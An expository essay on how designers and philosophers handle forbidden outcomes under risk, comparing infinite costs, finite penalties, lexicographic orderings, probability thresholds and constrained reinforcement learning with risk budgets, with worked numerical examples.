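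In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith gives a medical example. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose among three drugs that all cure the disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a one-in-100-million chance. If a death has infinite negative value, all three drugs have the same expected value, so a rule that permits any option with the highest expected value permits the most dangerous drug. Two deaths also count as no worse than one.

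A zero in a preference distribution leads to the same tie. A designer can break the tie by making the cost finite, ranking the options by something other than expected reward, or letting the agent treat very small risks as zero.

### Dead ends in planning

Planning researchers ran into this problem without writing an infinite cost into the task. In a stochastic shortest path problem, each step has a cost until the agent reaches a goal, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, so an agent there accumulates cost forever and its total is infinite. Some dead ends are harmless, such as a corner where a robot gets stuck, but a forbidden state that ends the task is also a dead end.

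Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study problems in which no policy is sure to avoid dead ends. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so they cannot be ranked by cost alone. For an infinite penalty, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld propose that the planner first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise the expected cost among the policies that tie.

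A planner can do this in two stages. It first finds P(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state s. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, describes how to calculate P(s) with ordinary planning methods by giving the step into the goal a cost of −1 and every other step a cost of 0. The lowest expected total cost from s is then −P(s), and the dead ends are the states where P(s) is 0.

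In the second stage, the planner keeps only the actions that preserve this probability, which are those with

Σ p(s′ | s, a) P(s′) = P(s)

It then looks for the cheapest policy among them. A trip that ends in a dead end still has an infinite cost, so one solution is to average only over the trips that arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of moving to s′, given that the trip succeeds, is p(s′ | s, a) × P(s′)/P(s). With c(s, a) for the cost of a step, the lowest average cost is

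J(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × P(s′)/P(s) × ( c(s, a) + J(s′) )

This is a form of exact conditioning, which earlier made the agent favour the short route. Here conditioning cannot increase the risk, because the first stage has already removed every action that would.

The second stage also prevents endless waiting. Waiting one step in a safe place doesn't change the agent's chance of success, so it always passes the first stage's test, even though an agent that always waits never reaches the goal. Once each step has a cost, waiting is never the lowest-cost choice.

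Averaging only over successful trips leaves out the cost of failed ones. Suppose two policies both reach the goal 90% of the time at a cost of 10. When the first fails, it gets stuck at once, while the second burns 1,000 units of fuel before getting stuck. The formula above gives both policies the same value. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan et al., 2017) also chooses the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest probability of success, but its criterion includes the cost of reaching dead ends.

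### Finite penalties and giving up

Kolobov and colleagues also consider a finite penalty for reaching a dead end. A simple penalty has an odd result: a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may cost more than a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 100, and the only action in some state costs 10.1 and reaches the goal 10% of the time and a dead end 90% of the time. The expected cost of that state is

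10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1

By this measure the agent would be better off in the dead end, which costs 100.

No single penalty rules out such cases in every problem. For any penalty C and any chance of success ε, an action that costs ε(C + 1) gives a total of

ε(C + 1) + (1 − ε)C = C + ε

In a fixed problem, though, a larger penalty can help. If the action in the example still costs 10.1, any penalty above 101 gives the state a lower cost than a dead end.

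The repair is to let the agent give up in any state by paying C, so that no state can cost more than that:

J(s) = min( C, min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] )

A planner can solve this equation in one stage, without finding the dead ends first, because their cost rises to C during the calculation.

Giving up makes sense for a delivery robot that can stop and wait for rescue. A car sliding towards a wall can't do that, and it still needs an action in the states where the plan is to give up. The penalty for giving up also matters. Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, find that methods with a zero-cost give-up action are biased towards failure. Their own method requires only a chosen probability of reaching the goal. On two standard test problems, including one about aircraft routing, its expected cost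 was significantly lower than that of a planner that always puts the probability of success first.

A large enough finite penalty can reproduce the choices of a planner that puts risk first, even when no policy is perfectly safe. Suppose policy 1 fails with probability q₁ and costs c₁ on average before any penalty, and policy 2 fails more often, with probability q₂, and costs c₂. Policy 1 has the lower total cost when

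C > (c₁ − c₂) / (q₂ − q₁)

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest. Under any penalty above that ratio, policies with a lower probability of failure rank higher, and cost only breaks ties.

For the two routes, the penalty has to exceed 390.04, compared with 390 when the long route was perfectly safe. The one-in-a-million risk that made an infinite cost useless barely changes the finite penalty the designer needs.

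### Lexicographic ordering

Ranking options by probability of success, highest first, and using cost only to break ties is called lexicographic ordering. The name comes from dictionaries, where words are sorted by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give each outcome two numbers, one for safety and one for reward. A safe outcome with reward r gets (0, r), and the forbidden state gets (−1, 0). Averaged over the possible outcomes, the two routes score

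short: (−0.01, 9.9)

long: (−0.000001, 5.999994)

The safety score is the negative of the probability of reaching the forbidden state. The long route has the higher score, so the agent takes it regardless of the rewards. By the same method, the doctor chooses the safest drug.

Over a sequence of steps, each reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so rewards that the agent collected before entering the forbidden state count for nothing. If an agent earns 5 and then faces a 1% chance of entering that state, the 5 counts as 4.95.

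Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem of this kind has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and involves no randomness. Ordinary Markov decision processes also have such a policy, but one may not exist when a designer maximises reward under a fixed limit on risk. The proof assumes that both scores are discounted by a factor below 1, but their formula for the probability of safety uses a factor of exactly 1. To rely on the theorem as stated, a designer would have to give distant dangers slightly less weight than immediate ones.

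The main drawback of this ordering is that the agent gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. Suppose it can also take a detour with a reward of only 0.01 and a risk one in a trillion lower than the long route's. The agent takes the detour. Over a trillion trips, it would earn about 6 trillion less reward than on the long route and enter the forbidden state about 999,999 times instead of 1,000,000. A finite penalty would have to be about 6 trillion to produce the same choice.

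The problem is worse when the agent estimates risks from data. Two estimates will almost always differ at least slightly, so the agent chooses based on estimation errors and hardly ever considers reward. Shakerinava and colleagues note that Wray and colleagues (2015) developed a version of lexicographic objectives with slack, which lets the agent fall short of the best score on one objective by an acceptable amount. They also grant that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

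*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* studies a criterion that ranks every trip that reaches the goal above every trip that does not, but still allows some risk. For example, a designer could score a failure as 0 and an arrival between 90 and 100, depending on its cost. If arriving by the short route scores 100 and by the long route 96, the short route still averages 99 with a 1% chance of failure, so the agent takes it. The disadvantage is that the best action can depend on how much the agent has already spent, as well as on its current state.

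### The continuity axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, showed in the 1940s when an agent's choices amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. The agent's preferences among gambles have to satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
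- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

To test continuity, let A be a reward of 10, B a reward of 6, and C the forbidden state. With a finite penalty, a gamble between A and C is as good as B when the chance of C is 4/(10 + penalty).

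| Penalty | Chance of the forbidden state at which the agent is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 90 | 4% |
| 390 | 1% |
| 3,999,990 | one in a million |
| Infinite | none |

In the last row, the mixture is better than B if the chance of the infinitely bad outcome is zero, and worse than B if the chance is any higher. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so an infinitely bad outcome violates continuity.

An infinite cost combined with expected reward also violates independence. The agent prefers a reward of 10 to a reward of 6. If each comes with a 1% chance of the forbidden state, both gambles are worth minus infinity, so the agent no longer prefers either one. A lexicographic ordering that compares risk first and expected reward second preserves the preference, because the scores are (−0.01, 9.9) and (−0.01, 5.94).

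The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying all the axioms except continuity can be represented by lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues add the condition that any chance of one particular outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. If preferences among the safe outcomes are continuous, two numbers are enough to represent all the preferences. A designer who wants an infinitely bad state and consistent choices under risk therefore has to accept this ordering, even though an agent that follows it will take the detour.

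Philosophers disagree about whether rational preferences must be continuous. Martin Smith points out that many people would refuse any risk of severe harm, however small, for a minor benefit. But many of them would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, although the trip has a tiny chance of killing someone. A lexicographic ordering that puts lives above headaches rules out the drive, however many headaches it would cure. Lazar argues in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that such small risks must be acceptable, but adds that if enough people take them for long enough, someone is sure to die for a trivial benefit.

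### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Absolutist moral theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked what these theories imply when a person does not know whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their main example, a skier is endangering several people, and someone could save them by killing the skier. If it is always wrong to kill a person who poses a threat unintentionally, the rescuer has to decide how likely it must be that the skier means harm before the killing is permissible.

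*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways an absolute prohibition could treat risk. It could forbid any chance of a violation, but this would rule out almost every act, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise or hurt someone. It could apply only when a violation is certain, but then it would forbid almost nothing. The natural compromise is to set a threshold and let good consequences justify only risks below it.

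Jackson and Smith object to the compromise because acts with risks below the threshold can together exceed it. With a threshold of 1.5%, the rule permits one trip by the short route, which has a 1% risk. Two trips have a combined risk of 1.99%, so the rule forbids the pair even though it permits each trip. Huemer considers this paradoxical, since two acts that are each appropriate whether or not the other takes place should also be appropriate together.

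One reply is to apply the threshold to the total risk of a series of acts. Huemer objects, using criminal courts as an example. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to exceed a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below 0.005%. After about 1,000 convictions close to this limit, the total risk would pass 5% and the courts would have to stop. If each juror counted only the risks from their own past trials, jurors in the same trial could need different standards of proof.

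The reply works better for an artificial agent than for a court. A policy covers everything the agent will do, so a designer can compare the total risks of whole policies instead of approving each trip separately. The designer still has to choose what period to count and whether to include other copies of the agent. A thousand copies with a 1% risk each would enter the forbidden state about ten times.

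Other defenders of a threshold apply it to the risk that each individual faces. Huemer tests this with a 10% limit and a soldier who can end a war in two ways. The soldier can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or destroy one city chosen at random from ten, each with a million civilians. The rule forbids the shooting and permits the bombing, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of dying, although a million deaths are certain. A designer who sets a separate limit for each of many forbidden states could make the same mistake and permit an action that is certain to reach one of them.

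### Deriving the threshold

Critics also object that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive one from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level or higher, and for some level it is more likely. This comparison does not use averages, so it still works when some values are infinite. It can break the tie between the three drugs because the safest one has the highest chance of a cure and the other outcome is the same for all three.

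In Tarsney's example, a person may have promised to help a friend paint a house but would rather watch a game. Keeping a promise is worth plus infinity, and breaking a promise is worth minus infinity. If there was no promise, painting is worth 5 and watching the game is worth 20. Let p be the probability that the person made the promise. Painting is worth at least 20 with probability p, and watching the game is worth at least 20 with probability 1 − p. Painting therefore dominates exactly when p is at least 0.5.

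This result depends on keeping a promise having infinite value, but avoiding a forbidden state usually earns only an ordinary reward. The short route has a 99% chance of a reward of 10 and the long route has no chance of that reward, so the long route does not dominate. It still would not dominate if the short route led to the forbidden state 98% of the time.

### Ignoring small risks

A designer can also break the tie by letting the agent ignore any outcome whose probability is below some limit. Martin Smith shows that the result then depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose a person picks a painkiller from a pile of ten million pills, ten of which are poisoned, and ignores any outcome less likely than one in five million. The chance of picking poison is one in a million, so the person takes it into account. But if the person treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome,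 each has a chance of one in ten million, and the person ignores them all. If the person also treats each harmless pill as a separate outcome, every outcome is ignored and there is nothing left to compare.

If an agent on a grid ignores outcomes below a fixed probability, a more detailed map could make a forbidden region look safer, because dividing the region into smaller squares lowers the probability of landing in each one. Ignoring only outcomes that are unlikely relative to the most likely one guarantees that at least one outcome remains, but dividing the map differently can still change which dangers the agent ignores.

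Martin Smith proposes that people ignore an outcome only if it is abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need one, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not. Dividing an outcome into parts does not make the parts more abnormal. On this view, a person could not ignore one poisoned pill in a pile of any size. To apply this rule, an agent would need a ranking of outcomes by abnormality, which a standard Markov decision process does not contain.

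*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes rounding the expected violation instead of the probability. The agent multiplies the severity of each violation by its probability, adds up the results and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some unit. It breaks ties using ordinary expected value. Because severity counts, the agent may ignore a small risk of one death but not the same risk of a billion deaths.

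If entering the forbidden state has a severity of 1 and the unit is 0.001, the short route's expected violation is 0.01 and the long route's rounds to zero, so the agent takes the long route. The detour's does too, so the agent does not give up its reward for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. With a unit of 0.1, all three expected violations round to zero and the agent takes the short route. The designer therefore has to choose the unit about as carefully as a finite penalty. Barrington suggests using a smaller unit after the agent has already taken some risks, so that it cannot divide a large risk into many small ones.

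Rounding also violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if an act is right whether or not some event happens, it is also right when the agent does not know whether it will happen. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, firing would kill her but save many other people. If it is empty, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie should not fire if he knows that the chamber is loaded, because killing is absolutely forbidden, and he has no reason to fire if he knows that it is empty. When he does not know, the 1% risk rounds to zero and the chance to save many lives justifies firing. Barrington accepts this result because firing is both permitted and potentially beneficial only when Ronnie is uncertain.

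### Whether a ban should have a price

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to happen has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. This is equivalent to a finite penalty. Options no longer tie at minus infinity, and dividing a danger into smaller parts does not change its total weight. A designer can still make W so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it.

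Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* gives the best philosophical defence of absolute bans. Lee-Stronach holds that doing good has moral value only if the person does not do certain wrongs, so a wrong need not be called infinitely bad. A lexicographic rule can express this without forbidding everything, since it permits a risky act when every alternative is riskier. Lee-Stronach grants that, under this rule, the slightest prospect of acting rightly also outweighs any amount of good.

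Lee-Stronach also describes a less strict rule, in which each additional benefit adds less value and the total approaches a limit. Martin Smith illustrates it with headaches. One headache has a disvalue of 1, two have 1.5, three have 1.75, and no number reaches the 2 assigned to a death. A certain death is then worse than any number of headaches, but a small chance of death can be better than a few headaches. The drawback is that the third person's headache counts for only a quarter as much as the first person's.

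Barrington argues for absolute bans in AI on the grounds that the agent's calculations may be wrong. If a system calculates that killing millions of people would be best, it is much more likely that its goals are wrong than that the killing is justified. A finite penalty offers less protection because a large enough error in the expected benefits would outweigh it. The argument is strongest for acts that would almost certainly cause such a disaster. It is much less useful when every option carries a one-in-a-million risk of one, because choosing any of them then doesn't suggest that the system's goals are wrong.

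## How large a finite penalty has to be

At the fork between the two routes, the short route is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × C on average and the long route is worth 6. The agent prefers the long route once

9.9 − 0.01C < 6, or C > 390

The penalty has to be 39 times the largest reward because the agent incurs it on only one trip in 100. As in the dead-end problems, the threshold is the extra reward for taking the risk divided by the extra risk, here 3.9/0.01 = 390. Halving the risk to 0.5% roughly doubles the threshold, to 790. If the agent makes a series of decisions, the delay before failure also matters, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

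### Inside and outside the viability kernel

Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty threshold exists for deterministic systems with bounded rewards, provided that an agent that leaves the viability kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, H.

Every deterministic system with finitely many states has such an H. An agent that could put off failure for more steps than there are states would have to visit some state twice. It could repeat that loop forever, so it must have started inside the kernel. Continuous systems may have no such limit. Suppose a pole's tilt doubles at every step and the agent cannot correct it. A perfectly upright pole never falls. One that starts at a millionth of the angle that counts as a fall lasts 20 steps, and one that starts closer to upright lasts longer.

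The proof compares the value of staying in the kernel with the value of leaving it:

staying: at least r_min/(1 − γ)

leaving: at most r_max/(1 − γ) − γ^H C

An agent in the kernel can stay there for ever and never incur the penalty, so at worst it earns the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. An agent that leaves might earn the highest reward, r_max, at every step, but it also incurs the penalty within H steps, when discounting still leaves at least γ^H of it. A larger C makes leaving worse and does not affect the guarantee for staying. Staying is therefore better whenever

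C > (r_max − r_min) / ( (1 − γ) γ^H )

Suppose the car approaching the wall has a top speed of 6, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9. Full braking can delay an unavoidable crash by at most five steps, so any penalty above 10/0.9⁵, or about 16.9, keeps the car in the kernel. To choose the penalty, the designer needs an upper limit on H but doesn't need to know which states are in the kernel.

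Inside the kernel, the agent then avoids the wall as it would under an infinite cost. Once the car has left the kernel, an infinite cost makes every action equally bad, but a finite penalty still gives the agent a reason to brake, because a later crash counts for less.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate their result with a simulated satellite, using a discount factor of 0.6 and penalties of 1, 111 and 136 for three reward designs. In one design, the value function was safe everywhere only when the penalty reached 111, about a hundred times the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 at the same discount factor, the general formula gives penalties of similar size, 89 if failure can take seven steps and 149 if it can take eight.

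With a large enough penalty, a designer can also recover the kernel from the value function. If rewards are never negative, every state inside the kernel has a value of at least 0, and a sufficient penalty gives every state outside it a negative value. In the satellite example, the dividing line could lie anywhere between −0.004 and 0, a gap so narrow that a learned value function would have to be accurate to separate the two groups.

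### Paying the penalty at every step

With the trap that Thomas and colleagues use, an agent that leaves the kernel can earn r_max for at most H steps before it starts to receive −C for ever. Leaving is then worth at most

( r_max(1 − γ^H) − C γ^H ) / (1 − γ)

Staying is still worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and failure within H = 100 steps, the penalty must exceed about 1.7 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 37,600 at 0.9. An agent with discount factor γ has a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The factor 1/γ^H is roughly exp(H divided by the planning horizon), so the required penalty grows exponentially when H is much longer than the planning horizon.

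The table compares both conventions for the same rewards and the same 100 steps.

| Discount factor | Planning horizon (steps) | Sufficient penalty, paid once | Sufficient penalty, paid at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 376,000 | 37,600 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3,380 | 168 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 273 | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,105 | 0.11 |

If a penalty is applied only once, the size needed is smallest when the planning horizon is about as long as the time to failure. With a longer horizon, the agent counts more future reward, and the single penalty has to outweigh all of it. A penalty applied at every step doesn't have to grow with the horizon in this way, because it lasts as long as the rewards it has to outweigh.

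All these figures assume the worst case, in which the agent earns the lowest possible reward inside the kernel and the highest outside it. A much smaller penalty may be enough in a particular problem.

### Random results

Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to actions with random results. They call an action p-safe if, after taking it, the agent can keep its chance of ever entering a forbidden state at or below p. An action is p-irrecoverable if that chance is at least p whatever the agent does next. They assume that a p-irrecoverable action leads to a forbidden state within H steps with probability at least q.

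To limit the value of such an action, they treat early failure and survival separately. If the agent fails within H steps, its return is at most the bound given above. If it survives that long, it might earn r_max for ever. A p-safe action, at worst, leads to immediate failure with probability p and otherwise earns r_min for ever. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent is sure to prefer the p-safe action if

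C > (1 − qγ^H) / (qγ^H − p)

provided that qγ^H is greater than p. With a discount factor of 0.99, H = 100 and q = 0.5, the product qγ^H is about 0.18. The sufficient penalty is 4.7 for a p of 1% and about 25 for a p of 15%.

When p is 20%, the argument does not establish that any penalty is large enough. Discounting makes a 50% chance of failure 100 steps away count as an 18% chance of failure now, so an agent may prefer it to an immediate 20% risk. Raising the penalty strengthens that preference. A designer who wants to minimise the total probability of failure therefore has to discount very little, or not at all.

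### Estimating the size during learning

Designers often don't know H, q or even the range of rewards before training. *ROSARL* (2023), a method for learning safe behaviour from rewards alone, estimates the penalty as the agent learns. Its target, called the Minmax penalty, is the smallest penalty that makes reward-maximising policies safe. The size of this penalty depends on the environment's diameter, roughly how long the agent can take to get where it is going, and its controllability, roughly how much the agent's choices affect the risk.

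During training, the algorithm records the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with

min( R_min, V_min − V_max )

If the lowest reward so far is −0.1 and the estimated values range from −2 to 0.9, the agent receives −2.9. This penalty estimate changes as the agent discovers better or worse outcomes.

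One test uses a grid with lava, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 at each step. In another, a simulated robot is placed among hazards, and any collision ends the episode. The method needs no hand-chosen penalty in either test, but it earned less reward when episodes continued after a collision.

The estimate can be far too small when the probability of entering the forbidden state is low. At the fork between the two routes, the values range from 0 to 10, so the formula gives a penalty of 10, but the agent takes the long route only if the penalty is above 390. The difference between the highest and lowest values measures how much the agent could gain, but the formula doesn't divide it by the 1% difference in risk. The formula works best when a choice almost completely determines whether the agent enters the forbidden state, such as whether to step into lava.

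### Problems with no sufficient size

Sometimes no finite penalty is large enough, even if a perfectly safe option exists. Suppose an agent can choose any risk x between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of √x for accepting it. With a penalty of C, the agent maximises

√x − Cx

The slope of this expression is 1/(2√x) − C, which is zero at

x = 1/(4C²)

With a penalty of 10, the agent accepts a risk of 0.25%, and with a penalty of 1,000, it accepts a risk of one in four million. No finite penalty in this example reduces the risk to zero, because the reward rises infinitely steeply with risk at x = 0. An infinite cost does make the agent choose x = 0.

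To find the threshold in general, let R(x) be the highest expected reward, before any penalty, that the agent can earn at risk x. The penalty has to exceed the largest value of

( R(x) − R(0) ) / x

For the reward √x this is 1/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. This difficulty does not arise in the dead-end problems of Kolobov and colleagues, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

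Mathematicians study the same question in optimisation, where they replace a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 with a penalty C × φ(g(x)), and φ is zero when x satisfies the constraint. The penalty is exact if some finite C gives the same solution as the constraint. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under constraints, notes that smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite C. Only certain penalties with a sharp corner can be exact, and only under further conditions.

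A simple case shows why the corner matters. Suppose an agent's reward is x and the rule is that x must not exceed zero. With a squared penalty, the agent maximises x − Cx² and chooses x = 1/(2C), which breaks the rule slightly however large C is. This happens because the squared penalty is flat at x = 0, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. The penalty C × max(0, x) has a corner at x = 0, so each unit of violation adds C from the start, and any C above 1 makes the agent stop at zero.

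The expected penalty for a forbidden state equals C times the risk, so it also has a corner at zero risk. It can therefore be exact, but only if the reward doesn't rise too steeply as the risk increases from zero. A reward of √x, where x is the risk, fails this condition because its slope is infinite at zero.

Massiani and colleagues prove that when a policy must keep some randomness, a large enough penalty makes it delta-safe, but the policy still has a small probability of leaving the kernel.

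One way to look for a large enough penalty is to raise it and watch the best achievable value. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies constrained reinforcement learning to reasoning in language models, analyses a series of growing penalties. A larger penalty can never raise the best value. A policy whose value is still finite when the penalty becomes infinite must enter the penalised region with probability zero. If every policy's value goes to minus infinity, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

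For the two routes, the best value falls from 9.9 to 6 as the penalty rises to 390, then stays there. If the long route had a one-in-a-million risk, the value would keep falling by 1 for every million added to the penalty. The rate of decline equals the risk of the agent's policy, so a designer who can solve the problem exactly can use it to find the lowest achievable risk.

If the agent's best value levels off as the penalty grows, the current penalty may still be too small. For example, if taking a risk x earns a reward of √x, the agent's best value under a penalty of C is 1/(4C). As C grows, this approaches zero, the value of taking no risk, but the agent still takes some risk at every finite penalty.

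### Risk budgets

Designers sometimes accept a small risk because avoiding it completely would be impossible or too costly. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a budget b to the usual model. The agent has to

maximise the average of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

while keeping the average of Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) at or below b

where t counts the steps from the start. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) gives a version with several costs. To limit the risk of a forbidden state, the designer can set c to 1 the first time the agent enters it and 0 otherwise. A budget of zero is then a complete ban.

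*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects that this model limits only the expected cost and cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. This is true of costs in general, but if the cost is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted expected value is the probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent certain to crash after 459 steps has an expected discounted cost of 0.0099 and meets a budget of 0.01.

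In general, no penalty can express a non-zero budget. Massiani and colleagues explain that their proof fails for such a budget because the values inside and outside the kernel are no longer independent. The best policy under a budget also does not always satisfy the Bellman equation, which requires the best action in a state to be the same however the agent got there.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.1, the budget is 0.01 and the penalty is 10. State A leads to state B. At B the agent can wait safely for no reward, or jump, which gives an immediate reward but causes a crash one step later. The designer applies the budget from whichever state the agent starts in.

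| Starting state | Discounted cost of jumping at B | Within the budget of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1² = 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.1 | No |

The constrained agent should jump if it started at A and wait if it started at B. An agent with a penalty of 10 jumps whenever the reward for jumping exceeds the discounted penalty of 1, regardless of where it started. If the reward is 2, it jumps even when it started at B and exceeds the budget. If the reward is 0.5, it waits even when it started at A and could have jumped within the budget. Changing the penalty changes the reward needed for the agent to jump, but that threshold remains the same for both starting states.

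### Options that a penalty never selects

The problem with budgets does not depend on discounting. Suppose we add a middle route with a 0.5% chance of entering the forbidden state and a reward of 7 on arrival, so that its average reward before any penalty is 6.965. If the budget is 0.5% and the agent has to choose one route, the middle route is best, because the short one exceeds the budget and the long one yields less reward.

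But the middle route is better than the long one only if the penalty is below 193, and better than the short one only if the penalty is above 587, so no penalty makes the agent choose the middle route. As the penalty rises past 390, the agent switches directly from the short route to the long one.

*Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning under limits on risk, gives an example with three actions and a risk limit that rises by 0.4 percentage points for each unit of expected reward. The planner chooses one action if the penalty is below 125 and another if it is above 125. No penalty makes it choose the third action, which is the best one within the limit.

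An agent that can choose at random can do better than the middle route. If it tosses a coin between the short and long routes, its risk is 0.5% and its average reward is 7.95. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that randomised policies are strictly more powerful for this kind of problem. A penalty of exactly 390 makes the two routes equal in value, so the coin toss is an optimal policy. Always taking the short route is also optimal, as is every other mixture of the two, so the penalty alone does not ensure that the agent takes the short route half the time.

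Shakerinava and colleagues compare constraints, penalties and lexicographic ordering for an agent travelling to a target, where cost is the length of the path and risk is the portion inside an unsafe region. In their example, the agent takes a shorter path through the region under the penalty, but goes around it under a risk limit of zero or a lexicographic ordering.

A larger penalty could also lead the agent around the unsafe region in many such cases. Suppose the region is a circle of radius r and the target is directly opposite the agent. The path across is 2r long, and the path around the edge is πr. A penalty of C per unit of distance inside raises the total for crossing to 2r(1 + C), so any C above about 0.57 keeps the agent out. However, the penalty cannot keep the agent within a chosen non-zero limit in every problem.

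### Recording the budget in the state

One way around the limitation is to add the remaining budget to the state. If z is the budget left and the agent incurs a cost of c, the budget for the next step is

z′ = (z − c)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the units of the next step. In the example with states A and B, an agent that starts at A has a budget of 0.01, which becomes 0.1 when it reaches B. An agent that starts at B has a budget of 0.01 there. A crash one step later has a discounted cost of 0.1, so only the first agent can jump without exceeding its budget. The two situations at B are now different states, so a penalty for ending with a negative budget can produce different actions in them.

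This turns a budget back into a ban on the states in which the agent has exceeded the budget, and the penalty only has to exceed a threshold. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) applies the idea with penalties on reward and shows that they can represent limits on the expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a cost, and on the average cost in the worst cases. On several benchmarks, its methods earned more reward than leading constrained methods, enforced the limits better, or both.

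The penalty in such a scheme can be hard for an agent to learn from. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) examines a version by Jiang and colleagues that applies no penalty until the budget runs out, then imposes the whole accumulated cost in a single step. The reward therefore jumps at z = 0, and the learned value function has to approximate the jump. The paper still considers this design more principled than an arbitrary fixed penalty, because the penalty grows with the violation.

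### Constraints or penalties

Most constrained methods also use a penalty, but they adjust it during training. The Lagrangian method raises a multiplier λ when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent is under:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η × (expected cost − b) )

where η sets the size of the adjustment. At the fork between the two routes, let the budget be zero, λ start at zero and η be 100. The multiplier rises by 1 at each update while the agent takes the short route. After about 390 updates the agent switches to the long route, the expected cost becomes zero, and λ stops rising. The method has found the penalty threshold without anyone calculating it.

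If the long route had a one-in-a-million risk, λ would never stop growing. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this is a useful warning, because it often means no policy can satisfy the constraint. With a budget of 0.5%, λ would hover around 390 and the agent would alternate between the routes. Its average risk would approach 0.5%, but stopping training at any one update would leave it with either a 1% risk or none.

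Ramirez and colleagues (2025), who argue for constraints over fixed penalties, grant that a penalty may describe some problems better. If a designer wants to discourage something but would accept it for a good enough reason, a constraint draws too sharp a line between acceptable and unacceptable results. Moderate tuning of a method the designer already knows may also give a satisfactory trade-off.

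They are less persuaded by the objection that constrained problems are hard to solve, because the penalty version is just as random and just as likely to have misleading local solutions, and the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty. *CSPO* adds that the penalty often has to be large or specific to the problem, which can make the agent too cautious.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) favours penalties for practical reasons. Citing earlier work, it argues that constrained methods need an explicit model of the policy, so they do not work with algorithms that learn only values. They must also track violations over whole trajectories and can handle only some kinds of constraint. A penalty works with almost any algorithm because it only changes the reward.

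Much of this disagreement matters less for forbidden states than for non-zero budgets. If a safe policy exists and the problem has finitely many states and actions, a budget of zero and a penalty above the threshold lead to the same optimal policies. A constrained method then has the advantage that it can search for the threshold, while a designer with reliable limits on rewards, risks and delays can calculate a large enough penalty in advance. With a non-zero budget, the constraint can express requirements that a fixed penalty on the original states cannot.

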